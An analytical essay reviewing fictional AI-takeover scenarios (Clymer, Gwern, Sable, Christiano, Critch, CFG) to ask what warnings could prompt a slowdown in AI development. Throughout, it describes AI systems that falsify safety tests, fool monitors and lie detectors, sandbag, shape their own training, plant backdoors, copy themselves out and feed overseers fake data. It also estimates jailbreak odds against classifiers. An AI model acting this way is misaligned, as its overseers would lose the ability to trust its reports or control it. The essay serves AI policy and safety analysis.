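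The wording of a ban on deployment matters too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. If the word is read broadly, the agreement between the United States and China might have covered U3's work at OpenMind, but the exceptions for research and the military would have given both governments an easy way around it.

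*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals before the US Congress that would intervene at different stages. The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It would also let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to include the power to ban fully automated AI research. In Clymer's story, the MONITOR Act would have held back Nova, and the SAFE AI Act could have held back U3.

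The second bill might still have come too late. The government could issue emergency orders to halt work almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. In Clymer's story, about that much time passes between the release of U3's predecessor and the pandemic. The emergency power would help only if officials had some reason to use it before the evaluators arrived.

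Companies can slow their own internal development. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him giving better security and alignment as the main reasons. Such a delay holds up a new model but doesn't stop the company from using its existing models for research. At OpenMind, a delay would have helped most before U3 existed, because once U3 was improving itself in small, continuous steps, there was no obvious next model to postpone.

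### When evidence stops working

In March 2026, U3 takes control of the computers in OpenMind's data centres, and from then on it decides the result of every experiment the company runs. Safety researchers are still trying to improve their lie detectors and decode U3's reasoning. U3 makes promising methods look worthless and flawed ones look like breakthroughs, and it gives OpenMind the apparent proof of loyalty the company was hoping for.

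As an invented example, suppose the researchers think there is a 30% chance that a model is hiding bad intentions. Their lie detector goes off for 60% of dishonest models and 5% of honest ones. If it stays silent, they should lower their estimate to about 15%. If two more independent tests of the same quality are also silent, the estimate should fall to about 3%.

Suppose the model controls the detector. The detector will stay silent whether or not the model is honest, so the researchers' estimate should remain at 30% however many tests they run. But if they don't know this, they will do the same calculation as before, arrive at 3%, and become ten times less worried without having learned anything. Testing is then worse than not testing, because a company that had run no tests would still be at 30%.

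The story's main claim about timing is that after March 2026, OpenMind can no longer produce the evidence needed to prompt a slowdown. That evidence must be a result that could have come out differently if the model were safe, as the cheating in 2025 was. The researchers may still be as careful and as willing to stop as before, but they see only what U3 lets them see.

The claim applies only to evidence from machines that U3 controls. The competitors' AI systems are still making their accusations after March, and officials ignore them for political and commercial reasons, not because U3 has falsified them. A laboratory with its own computers could also have tested a copy of U3, but OpenMind would have had to hand over its most valuable secret, which is close to unthinkable in the story's United States. The transparency rules in *AI 2040* would have made such a test possible.

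OpenMind also has more to lose by acting on evidence as the story goes on. U3 estimates that if the company discovered how thoroughly its systems were compromised, it would need nearly six months to clean them using human labour. The closest competitors are four months behind, so OpenMind would lose its lead by doing so. Clymer doubts in the interview that any company would accept this. In 2025, OpenMind had weaker evidence, but it could have gone back to readable reasoning or checked more of U3's experiments without giving up as much.

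If someone finds traces of the intrusion, U3 plans to blame an outside attacker and offer to help. OpenMind would then probably tighten its defences against outsiders. The discovery could therefore lead to the wrong kind of slowdown, or to none, unless the investigators could establish who was responsible without U3's help.

Clymer has made the same argument outside fiction. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) set out recommendations from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. They warn that AI agents could falsify the results of critical safety experiments. They say that by the time agents automate most of a company's research, its staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains and tests its models, and should not rely on AI to judge the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it. The company should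 also be able to detect agents that use large amounts of computing power for unapproved purposes.

Their test for whether agents have automated most of a company's research is whether doing without them would hurt its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. OpenMind almost certainly meets this test by late 2025, when U3 is writing nearly all the code and employees are looking at a hundredth of its experiments.

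Clymer and colleagues stress that their thresholds are for communication and don't trigger any action. They also say that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, which is longer than OpenMind has. A company that started preparing only when it reached the threshold would not be ready until long afterward. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from its own takeover scenario, where the best time to intervene is before automated research starts to speed up progress.

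### How likely and how fast

Clymer stresses that the story is not a prediction, and he doesn't expect AI to advance as quickly or be as hard to control as he describes. In the interview accompanying The Cognitive Revolution's reading, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 40% and the chance of AI that broadly competes with humans within a year at about 30%. He says that if both happened, he would expect events to go roughly as they do in the story.

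The 40% therefore covers takeovers at any speed and by any route. If speed made no difference to the danger, multiplying the two figures would give about a 12% chance of progress this fast followed by a takeover. Clymer's worries about haste suggest he would put it somewhat higher. The specific sequence of events in the story would still be much less likely than that.

The story's speed is the easiest part to criticize. Clymer bases it partly on a graph of the longest tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. He says this length rose from about two minutes to two hours in a year. He concedes that one year of data is little evidence of whether the trend will continue, but he finds it odd that people pay the trend so little attention.

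Clymer's forecast about programming was close. Kwon and Casper cite a report by Amodei that AI was generating about 90% of Anthropic's code, and in June 2026 Quartz (2026) reported the company's own figure of more than 80% of code contributions. The rest of his timetable was much too fast. The summer of 2026 passed without a war or a pandemic started by AI. When the interviewer, Lukas Petersson, asked whether the story would go the same way if AI took five years, Clymer called the question interesting, but they left it open. A slower pace would plausibly help, since OpenMind's safety staff mainly lack time. It wouldn't help much if the company used the extra years as it uses the months in the story.

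Petersson also doubts that training of this kind would give a model ambitions. Such training works best in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and it's hard to see which reward would teach a model that humans govern themselves badly. Clymer replies that no reward has to teach it. A model that thinks for long enough may arrive at such ideas by itself and keep them, as the safety staff discuss over lunch. The reply explains how a model's goals could drift, but it doesn't establish how often this happens or whether the new goals would be dangerous.

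Biology is another obstacle, because experiments on living things take days or weeks however fast an AI can think. Clymer has U3 replace many of them with simulations and finish in about four months what scientists thought was at least ten years away. He says he isn't a biologist and that all this is very uncertain. But a reader can find the weapon implausible and still accept the account of the warnings, because OpenMind's staff, the press and the government all miss chances to slow development before U3 has a weapon.

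Clymer interrupts the story to admit that he struggled to write the second half. He was 22, had not studied biology seriously since school, and was trying to invent plans for something far cleverer than himself. He worried that he was using superintelligence to fill every gap in the plot. He asks readers who think that an experiment would take too long, or that governments would do something else, to remember the difference between a Sunday afternoon blogger and the AI he is describing. This is a fair warning against judging U3 by its author's ideas, but it could answer any objection, so it can't make the plot more likely.

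U3 suffers a few setbacks. The war doesn't turn nuclear, as U3 had hoped, and U3 leaves some of its AI rivals alone because their data centres are too well defended. But none of this changes the result. In the interview, Clymer is more optimistic about resistance than his story suggests. He expects some powerful AI systems to be aligned and thinks they could help find and stop the others. He also thinks misalignment becomes much less likely if companies try hard to prevent it, for instance by using AI agents to examine what their models are thinking, or by keeping to readable designs for a time even if these are less competitive. In the story, OpenMind's researchers do some of this examination, but the company has given up readable designs.

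*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a general complaint that a series of plausible steps in such stories can add up to an implausible whole. Defenders answer that a detailed story forces critics to say which step they reject. To illustrate the complaint, suppose each of Clymer's six warnings had a 20% chance of causing a real slowdown, independently of the others. Each warning would be likely to fail, but the chance that all six would fail is only about 26%.

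The warnings are not independent, however. The four-month lead makes OpenMind unwilling to wait for better evidence, and the contest with China makes officials unwilling to listen to OpenMind's competitors. If rivalry is strong enough to make people ignore one warning, they will probably ignore several, so the chance that all of them fail is higher than 26%. The sequence is much less believable to someone who thinks a single serious incident, such as the hacking of a rival's computers, would have changed how companies and governments viewed the race.

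## Scenarios in which nothing prompts a change of course

Clymer's characters hear the warnings and continue anyway. In some other stories, the people who could stop development never get a warning they recognise, because the AI conceals what it is doing or acts before anyone can respond. In others, harm builds gradually while people repair each fault separately as it appears. There are also stories in which the AI does what its owners ask and never seizes power, but development continues until people no longer matter much to it.

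Of the five stories below, only the last gives calendar years. The others are AGI scenarios in the same loose sense as Karnofsky's.

### Concealment and speed

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) opens with a researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook, who has written a paper about HQU, a program that evolves neural networks by trial and error. A peer reviewer complains that the paper needs error bars because a few earlier runs improved anomalously. The researcher thinks the worry is silly, starts another run and goes out to bars in San Francisco.

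At three in the morning, HQU abruptly gets better at a whole class of problems. This appears as a small bump on the company's graphs, which average over everything HQU is learning. HQU can now reason about itself, and it assigns a tiny probability to being Clippy, an AI from a story in its training text that turns on people to make paperclips. The reward it imagines from seizing control of its own scoring is so large that even this tiny probability is enough to make it act. It breaks into a badly written website and copies itself out. The alarms on outgoing data do not go off, because 50 terabytes is a trivial amount at MoogleBook.

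The AI, which now thinks of itself as Clippy, assumes that its makers keep careful logs and are already hunting for it. Hiding for years would be safer if they had noticed nothing, but there is only one copy of it and discovery would finish it, so it acts quickly. Within days, while the researcher still hasn't followed up on the run, it robs a cryptocurrency, rents computing power at $50 million an hour and uses a flaw in the Linux operating system to take over about a billion devices.

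Branwen's story includes a slowdown prompted by a crisis, but it happens before the story begins. After a disaster called the FluttershAI incident, an agreement known as the Taipei Entente came into force. It slows internal development by requiring anyone planning a training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, a measure of total computation, to give a month's notice and get approval from an ethics board. Branwen doesn't say what FluttershAI did.

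The limit fails because it is based on computation rather than ability. FluttershAI apparently needed more than 75,000 petaflop-days, so the limit leaves a margin of a third, which shrinks as training gets more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year (an invented rate), a new FluttershAI would fit under the limit after about seven months. The researcher knows the limit may be out of date and doesn't care. He also has a reason to stay below it, since a month's notice would make him miss the deadline for answering his reviewers.

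A second warning comes on the Monday after the escape. A national laboratory runs LevAIthan, the most carefully designed AI in the story. It consists of many weak models that communicate in readable language, with people and frozen models placed among them to block hidden messages. LevAIthan detects anomalies in markets and social media, but its human safety checks slow it down. Late in the day it sends its overseers the message "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The middle managers who read this aren't authorized to push buttons but can check for a false alarm, so they start a second run and an audit. Drones under Clippy's control disable LevAIthan before they can finish.

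That Monday is probably the last point at which anyone could have changed the outcome. Clippy had already spread too widely to erase, but it had not yet trained the far more capable successor that came online on Thursday. The managers would have needed to know that the warning was genuine, or to have had permission to act first and audit afterwards. Stopping HQU on the night of the run would have taken much less. It escaped during an unusually long episode in which the nearly perfect system scored zero. An auditor would have found that strange, but MoogleBook did not employ one.

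On Wednesday somebody finally takes apart one of Clippy's copies, and on Thursday large parts of the internet shut down under old plans. The shutdown mostly removes the companies that obey regulations, causes a worldwide recession, and leaves most of Clippy's networks running.

The Sable story, which takes up the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is a purer case of concealment. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company named Galvanic finishes training Sable and sets it to work overnight on difficult math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unresolved when the book came out. Sable runs for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI.

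Galvanic has been careful by the standards of these stories. It has trained its models not to escape, and its methods all worked on earlier models. But Sable reasons in vectors, as Clymer's U3 does, and after an hour its thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitors can no longer recognise a thought about escape. Sable also has too many thoughts for people to read. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, quotes the book's estimate that Sable produces over a trillion vectors that night. If each were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think them all.

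Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on the thoughts that accompany its correct answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have while it solves a few of the easier problems. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention. In the morning the engineers are pleased and go ahead with the training. Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies begin to coordinate.

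That morning is the last time Galvanic alone could have stopped Sable. Its engineers would have needed to know that they couldn't rely on the monitors' silence, because they had tested the monitors only on models that thought differently. They might have found this out without understanding Sable, for example by getting a copy to reason about escaping and checking whether the alarm went off. If it didn't, they would have had a reason to wait before training on the night's work.

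Sable later causes a disaster that everyone can see. In response to the threat of competition from other AIs, particularly in military laboratories it can't reach, it designs a virus that gives people up to 12 types of cancer about a month after a mild cold. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead. But a catastrophe can prompt a slowdown in AI only if people connect it with AI, and the evidence here points to a human researcher. When the police arrest him, he says an AI gave him the idea of making a beneficial virus, but the logs show that his model repeatedly warned him against it.

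The pandemic then makes a slowdown nearly impossible. Sable-mini, a smaller version that Sable has secretly rewritten, can propose a personal cure after analyzing a patient's genome for an hour, so the world devotes every GPU to running it. If one GPU handled one patient an hour, switching off 100,000 of them for a day would leave 2.4 million people without a treatment. The shortage of workers also ends all resistance to automation. Someone who wanted to stop at this point would need to know that Sable had caused the pandemic, and would still need to find another source of cures.

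### Gradual harm and repeated repairs

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) unfolds gradually. Outer alignment is about whether the goal people train a system to pursue is the one they really want. In the story, machines faithfully pursue their training goals, but those goals aren't what people really want.

In one scenario, AI systems gradually take over factories, shipping, investment and weapons design. People soon can't judge a factory design or an investment argument themselves, so they judge by results, which are sometimes misleading. For example, a financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications to make everything there look fine.

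People fix all of these problems. They penalise the adviser when a fraud comes to light, even long afterwards, score the factory on the corrected audit, and check on the city by satellite. These fixes are better than the one applied to the stalling chatbot in *What 2026 looks like*, because each brings the reward closer to what people want. Cities stay safe, and people become healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

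The machines, though, learn to bring about a world in which nobody ever reports a problem. While people can check, the easiest way to do that is to prevent problems. But the economy grows more complicated, and machines start to build the sensors, keep the records and enforce the law. Eventually they seize the sensors and data centres, stop or kill anyone who might interfere, and replace the incoming data with data that always shows good news.

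People in the story respond to danger many times, but none of their responses is a slowdown. When drones become able to steal and kidnap without being traced, cities put up automated defences, and new rules make attacks easier to attribute. States sign treaties against the worst abuses. For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why some development is dangerous, and people make real changes because of it. But people strongly prefer measures that don't make them less competitive, and they can always find some. The story therefore belongs among the scenarios in which nothing triggers a slowdown.

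Some of them do think about stopping. For a while, they still understand enough to shut down the new factories, or leave them idle while experts work out what is going on. They let this last good moment pass because a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and their AI systems can show them good forecasts of this. To act, they would have needed to know that they would lose the ability to check, and to have some assurance that China would stop too. It is hard to believe they will lose that ability when every check so far has succeeded.

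Later warnings have less effect because a watchdog trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and people grow numb. When people investigate, ordinary AI auditors report that nothing is wrong, while more suspicious auditors always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way a human would understand.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch tells a related story in which no particular AI or company is to blame. Companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends business decisions. Companies that automate less fall behind, and eventually a "production web" of automated companies trades mostly within itself and slowly uses up the farmland, water and air that humans need.

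In one of Critch's several versions, people ask for a slowdown. Governments first demand detailed reports on the companies' activities, but some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries either follow or lose importance. When citizens later ask their governments to shut down the production web, the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The last chance was the earlier dispute over reports, when governments would have needed to understand that cheap goods didn't prove good intentions and to agree on one standard before any country undercut it.

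Critch varies the story to show that the outcome doesn't depend on whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, or whether banks adapt or get replaced. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going, and the straggler soon catches up. Similarly, an incident that discredits one company would probably slow only that company, and its competitors would take over its business. Critch therefore thinks that giving each AI and company better goals is valuable but arguably not enough unless people also reduce the competitive pressure.

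### Continued development without a takeover

In L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025), the usual reason for alarm is absent. By 2027, researchers know how to train a model to accept changes to its goals, and the technology for controlling AI arrives in time. The story ends very differently from both endings of *AI 2027*. Humans survive, many of them in comfort, but lose nearly all influence over what happens.

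The best opportunity for an evidence-driven slowdown comes in late 2027. Anthropic has trained a model that its leaders consider AGI, and they brief senior American officials, including President Trump. Nobody has hidden anything, but the briefing has little effect. The officials can't see why this model is special. Models had already become too clever for most people to tell apart, and the officials think that whatever "the singularity" was supposed to mean, it probably happened when AI learned to write software. Google and OpenAI, for commercial reasons, have also been describing AGI as a gradual boost to the economy.

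Other people in the story do want to slow down. A movement of "AI Deletionists" hopes to return to the technology of 2020. Political groups worried about office jobs take over the existing campaign for a pause. In 2028 the European Union requires human involvement in many company and government tasks, which delays the spread of AI there by a few years and causes Europe to lose its geopolitical influence. After a chemical attack planned with extensive help from AI, Anthropic and several governments work on stricter identity checks for customers who use AI agents.

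In the mid-2030s, India, Bangladesh and Brazil go much further. Robots have destroyed their export industries, and in most developing countries the gains from automation go to a small elite. The three countries close their borders to nearly all trade, declare themselves "human-only" and ban every neural network and robot. These restrictions slow AI and have a clear economic cause, so the story only partly fits the category of scenarios in which nothing prompts a slowdown. Only the United States and China lack such a trigger, but companies there develop the most capable AI.

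Development continues there for several reasons that reinforce one another. Neither country can risk letting the other have the robots first. Within each elite, anyone who drops out of the competition loses influence to someone who stayed in. Ordinary people also benefit from growth, even if governments spend barely 1% of their resources on them. Between 2035 and 2040, the robots' capacity for work rises from the equivalent of about a billion people to 4.5 trillion, on average a little more than fivefold per year. By then, the humans who own all this on paper don't understand it, but they see their wealth going up and "have no reason to call a stop to it".

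In the United States, the last chance to change course is probably the 2032 election. People still make the major strategic decisions in the early 2030s, and governments still need workers and soldiers. The Democrats campaign for laws to keep humans involved in decisions, and the Republicans for a scheme that lets small businesses own robots and rent them out. The Republicans narrowly win, but neither party's programme restricts how capable the machines become.

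To push for a slowdown, voters would have needed to know that controlling each AI wouldn't give people collective control over the future. In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, L Rudolf L describes a thousand people giving orders to a thousand obedient AIs, after which competition determines which orders lead to more power. Voters would also have needed to understand where their bargaining power came from. The story borrows the idea of an "intelligence curse", modelled on the resource curse of oil states, in which a government that gets its income from machines has less reason to look after its citizens. A slowdown could have given people time to secure guarantees while governments still depended on them. One reader of the story suggested a constitutional amendment of that kind, which would be easier to obtain now than later.

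Another reader questioned the assumption that makes the story peaceful. If researchers judge their training methods by obvious tests, in which they tell a model that it is free and watch what it does, a clever model may recognise the test. Passing would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in real situations. In both L Rudolf L's story and Sable's, a company trains a powerful model, applies methods that worked before and gets reassuring results, so people in 2027 would have no simple way to tell which story they were in.

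### Is the missing trigger just a choice by the author?

Critics of the Sable story object that an AI with dangerous tendencies should show them in small ways while it is still too weak to do much harm. Companies release models of steadily growing ability, so users should run into whatever the companies' own tests miss long before a model can kill everyone. For a story to avoid these warnings, its AI has to go from harmless to undetectable in a single step. Sable does this in one night, with the help of a humanlike memory, a new method that improves its thinking as it runs on more machines, and reasoning that nobody can read.

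AI in Context removed several of these features for a 40-minute video of the story. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights. The makers wanted the AI to be more like current models and to show that a risky scenario doesn't need a major breakthrough. The change supports their point about capability but makes concealment harder, because a model that reasons in words leaves notes that somebody could read the next morning.

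A warning sign does nothing until somebody understands it and can act on it. Branwen's story contains plenty of signs, though it is supposed to be about an AI too fast to notice. The reviewer sees the anomalous runs, cryptocurrency traders work out how the theft happened, and security experts start analysing the worm that carries Clippy from device to device. Each sees only part of what is happening and has a more ordinary explanation for it. LevAIthan does put the parts together, but its message goes to people who aren't allowed to act on it.

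Christiano gave a similar answer when a reader asked why some inspection AI wouldn't expose the others to earn a large reward. He agreed that if it could explain the plot in terms humans could follow, people would find out, because they would train systems to explain it. His story requires plans that look acceptable even after someone has pointed out every catch. He considers this one way the story is more pessimistic than his own expectations.

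The objection is strongest against stories in which no sign appears at all, and much weaker against those in which people misread the signs. Even when people misread the signs, much depends on the author's choices. L Rudolf L mentions that by 2026 anyone with a subscription to a good model can attack existing software much more easily, and then has defenders win over the following years. Mr Beastly, in *An Alternate History of the Future, 2025-2040*, found the timeline very reasonable up to that sentence and began a rewrite from there. In a comment on the original, he calculated that if one chip took ten minutes to find and fix a bug, 100,000 chips could deal with a million bugs in 100 minutes. People would then have to review the fixes and install them on old bank computers, household devices and everything else connected to the internet, which could take far longer than attackers would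 need. If he is right, the same assumptions about AI lead to a public crisis in 2026 that the original story lacks and that could trigger a slowdown.

According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares predict only their story's ending, which is that humanity stands no chance against superintelligent AI if development continues in a competitive arms race. They therefore assume, rather than predict, that development doesn't slow down. Christiano places his story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations for how hard alignment is, how competently society behaves and how badly things turn out. He doubts that people would manage the repairs as well as they do in the story. He thinks a messier version is also likely, in which AIs commit fraud and theft everywhere much earlier and the institutions that should correct them break down. People would then see far more signs of trouble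 but be less able to respond.

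## Accidents and public crises as the trigger

In "Diplomacy", one of CFG's five scenarios, an AI system escapes and steals a modest sum, and people catch it while they can still respond. Critics of the Sable story expect this sort of early, visible failure. The scenario also includes alarming research papers in 2026 and a developer's public plea for a halt in 2029. Much the same governments and companies respond each time, so readers can roughly compare what the different triggers achieve.

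### Papers, a delayed product and an escape

By 2026, companies in "Diplomacy" rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and their models have learned to cheat. A model given a hard programming problem may rewrite the test that checks its answer. The companies use models without safety restrictions for their own research and sell much weaker models to the public.

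The most cautious of the three leading American developers publishes several worrying papers that year. In the most alarming one, a production model has accidentally developed a tendency to seek power and has nearly copied itself to an outside server. Technical experts take this seriously, but policymakers find the results neither striking nor easy to understand. Still, the papers prompt American, European and Chinese researchers to begin working together, and Britain and Canada to host an AI Security Summit in September 2026. China gets no formal invitation, but many of its leading researchers attend and help set up a working group on verifying future AI treaties.

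The next piece of evidence comes around New Year, when the leading company, FrontierAI, lets a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test its newest model. CAISI finds that the model could greatly speed up the creation of dangerous pathogens if anyone got around its safeguards, and asks for more time. The chief executive agrees to delay the product, and CAISI approves a staged release in September 2027, about nine months later.

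That slowdown is evidence-driven but covers only deployment. FrontierAI keeps using its models internally, and the fault that later causes the crisis arises during that internal use. The product is called Nova, like the unrelated office assistant in Clymer's story. It has learned in training to pursue goals over long periods, and it has repeatedly run into rules it can't override, such as a ban on making payments. Some months before the crisis, one copy of Nova hides several backdoors in important systems while helping engineers improve the company's security. FrontierAI shuts that copy down before it can use them. Later copies start with no memory of what it did, so the backdoors remain unused.

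To serve millions of users after the release, FrontierAI runs Nova partly on other companies' less secure servers. One user keeps telling Nova to make fast profits by trading cryptocurrency. Nova finds its own backdoor again and works out that a copy beyond the company's control would be freer to do what the user wants. The AI models meant to catch this miss it. Nova copies itself to rented servers in several countries with lax enforcement of cybercrime laws. The copies share a memory and promote a new cryptocurrency through thousands of fake accounts. They also write personalised scam messages and steal amounts small enough to escape fraud detection.

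FrontierAI is slow to notice. Researchers at a digital forensics nonprofit recognise Nova's writing style in several scams, and FrontierAI, US Cyber Command and the big cloud providers then shut the servers down. By then the copies have made about $140,000.

Within weeks of the news, AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas. Senior people resign from FrontierAI and from the government institute, and the president calls on American companies to pause deployments until people understand the situation better. At a summit in Washington in early 2028, countries agree to pool money for alignment research and to create a Global AI Security Institute in London. The European Commission pledges 35% of the computing capacity in its new AI "gigafactories" to safety and security research. The leading companies promise to share alignment techniques even when secrecy would give them an advantage. Plans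 for an international monitoring agency stay vague because some countries want a new body and others want to expand the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

By the middle of 2028, work on more capable models has resumed in the United States and China. It is unclear how much of it ever stopped, because CFG's summary mentions a months-long pause in development, but in the story the president asks only for a months-long pause in deployments. The longer-lasting results are tighter security, more spending on alignment, a hotline between the American and Chinese presidents, and a much warier public. Millions of "AI-refusers", previously a small fringe, start to choose businesses that guarantee human service.

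### Why a $140,000 theft achieved more than the papers

The worst of the 2026 papers describes almost the same behaviour as the 2027 escape, so a minister who had read the paper carefully would already have known most of what the escape showed.

The framework in *Warning shots for AI existential risk* helps explain the difference. To provoke a response, an event should come early enough for people to act on it, make a strong impression, happen over a short time, and be at least partly unexpected. The papers came early enough, but they appeared over months and nobody had lost any money. The escape happened on a specific date and cost its victims a specific sum. It also surprised a different group of people, politicians and voters. Experts who knew the papers had been half expecting something like it.

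The escape was harder to dispute, too. Readers of a paper about a model that nearly got out have to trust the company's account of what would have happened next, and competitors can call a company with a reputation for caution alarmist. With Nova, an outside nonprofit noticed the scams, the military helped end them, and the company that admitted the breach had strong reasons to play it down. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets a similar standard, under which a model has to subvert security measures in a way that only misalignment and an attempt to escape would explain. Nova comes close. It had hidden the backdoors before the greedy user came along, which weakens a sceptic's argument that it was just doing what that user told it to.

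Earlier research deserves some of the credit too. After the escape, policymakers turn to it and begin to take its arguments seriously. If Nova had escaped before those papers existed, people might well have treated the affair as an unusual case of fraud. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the author recalls being jolted into action by seeing a computer talk, and compares this to tipping the first in a long row of dominoes. Most of the work had gone into setting them up, by thinking in advance about what such an event would mean. The author adds that several earlier warning shots failed because even the experts couldn't agree on what was happening.

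The size of the theft also helped, because an AI able to steal $140 billion could probably also have evaded the forensics researchers. Because Nova was clumsy, people could identify it, shut it down and hold a summit with every institution intact.

The quick response to Nova is an assumption of the scenario, so it doesn't show that governments would really act that fast. CFG's baseline assumptions for "Diplomacy" include a widely publicised incident that sparks international cooperation and public concern that drives governments to act. What happens next in the scenario is more informative, because development returns to full speed within months even though CFG assumes that a crisis would unite governments.

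### A developer asks for a halt

In February 2029, EthosAI, the most safety-conscious American company, announces that it has reached the limits of its safety framework. It can no longer make the public release of its newest model safe enough. Its classifiers, separate models that detect misuse, catch 95% of attempts to bypass the safeguards, but a single successful one could help terrorists build a biological weapon.

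An attacker could get past classifiers with a 95% detection rate by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^n, which is about 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. An attacker who learned from each failure would have better odds, unless the company banned the account first.

EthosAI asks the American and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally. It warns that people could lose control of a powerful system during training, before its release. This is the first time in the story that a major company has publicly called for a pause in development.

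The president's advisory council splits. Some members, strongly influenced by the Nova affair, now regard AI itself as the greatest threat to national security, while others still think the main threat is China. A full halt would be hard to check, because the verification technology from the 2026 working group isn't ready and either country could run a secret project. The president calls his Chinese counterpart on the hotline, and they compromise. Companies may continue internal development but may not release more capable models to the public. The two countries also agree to ban open-source models trained with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of the computation used to train a model.

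The agreement addresses only one of EthosAI's two reasons for a halt. A ban on release makes it much harder for terrorists to use the models, but it does nothing about a loss of control in training. The agreement in Clymer's story has the same gap. In both stories, the governments choose a ban on release partly because it is easier to check.

The most durable restriction in "Diplomacy" thus follows a developer's warning, without any new harm. But the warning would probably have failed without the hotline and the advisory council, and the earlier accident led to the hotline and half of the council. In CFG's "Take-off" scenario, too, a company named EthosAI urges the American government to slow down, in late 2027, but there has been no embarrassing AI escape by then, and the government ignores the company. This suggests that a public accident can make people more willing to act on later evidence,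 though "Take-off" also assumes that officials consider any delay that might help a rival unacceptable, which could also explain their inaction.

### The same ban with two outcomes

Both endings of "Diplomacy" begin with the ban on public release. In "Licensed utopia", AI researchers working with superhuman coding systems soon find ways to make models much harder to misuse. The two governments partly relax the ban and let companies run their next models in a few highly secure data centres. In October 2029, FrontierAI learns to read a model's internal workings well enough to detect deception with high accuracy. Six months later, researchers announce a general solution to scheming, in which older, trusted models evaluate newer ones and suggest corrections.

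Governments agree on a permanent system only after that. Following a year of debate, the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries sign a treaty in late 2031. Companies may develop models freely up to a set level of capability. They need a licence to go above it, which requires standard alignment methods, frequent audits and on-site inspections, and a 25% tax on AI. The treaty countries share the tax revenue. They review the capability level every year and can raise it by a supermajority. The IAEA enforces the rules because there is little time to build a new agency.

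The treaty countries can use this licensing system to slow development again. When a state outside the treaty tries to steal a licensed company's model, investigators discover that someone has blackmailed two researchers into giving up important ideas. The treaty countries respond by suspending new licences and tightening security. They can act quickly because they already have a licensing authority, whereas after the Nova affair the president could only make an appeal.

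In "Unstable pause", alignment research falls behind. Companies switch to models that no longer reason in readable text, as OpenMind does in Clymer's story. The ban on release also hurts this research, because universities and safety institutes outside the United States can't get the newest models and have to test their ideas on older ones, which may be too simple to hide anything. Safety experts suggest sharing the newest models with a few trusted scientists. The US government hesitates because sharing them could reveal military capabilities, and the Chinese government has similar worries.

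By mid-2031, FrontierAI can run tens of thousands of AI scientists at about fifty times human speed. Its chief executive tells a new president that using them widely would bring growth and keep the country ahead of China. The president approves a twelve-month "controlled pilot" in sealed government computing clusters, and China does the same within days. Both governments call the pilots confidence-building measures, but generals on each side treat them as a sprint. The agreement has held for a little over two years.

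The endings differ mainly in whether researchers solve the technical problem in time. A slowdown only delays the danger, so its value depends on what people do in the meantime, and the type of slowdown affects what they can do. A ban on release cuts off outside safety researchers' access to the models, while the people trying to make them more powerful keep theirs. "Licensed utopia" has the same disadvantage at first, but in CFG's scenario the breakthroughs happen anyway, partly inside FrontierAI. Governments that wanted the better ending could require companies, as part of the ban, to give independent researchers secure access to unreleased models.

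### Other harms in the CFG scenarios

Apart from "Arms race", where rivalry between states drives events, CFG's other three scenarios change course for quite different reasons.

- In "Plateau", progress slows because data and money run short, and in one ending a wave of hacking with freely available models leads the United States, the EU and China to ban the open publication of large new ones.
- In "Big AI", deepfakes of the president and of key American allies help persuade the United States to restrict large open-weight models.
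- In "Take-off", nothing slows development before 2032, when people in the better ending choose to pause and reflect after AI has already brought abundance, while people in the worse ending lose control.

Nobody decides on the shortage in "Plateau", so it isn't strictly a slowdown. The bans in "Plateau" and "Big AI" are deliberate, but they cover only downloadable models above 10^26 FLOP. Such restrictions are much easier to get when the most powerful companies stand to gain from them. In one ending of "Big AI", the leading companies expect to pass 10^28 FLOP internally within the year, a hundred times the limit. Their executives have lobbied for the ban, which also removes cheap competition. After the ban in "Plateau", companies with closed models sell stronger ones to small firms that need protection from hackers.

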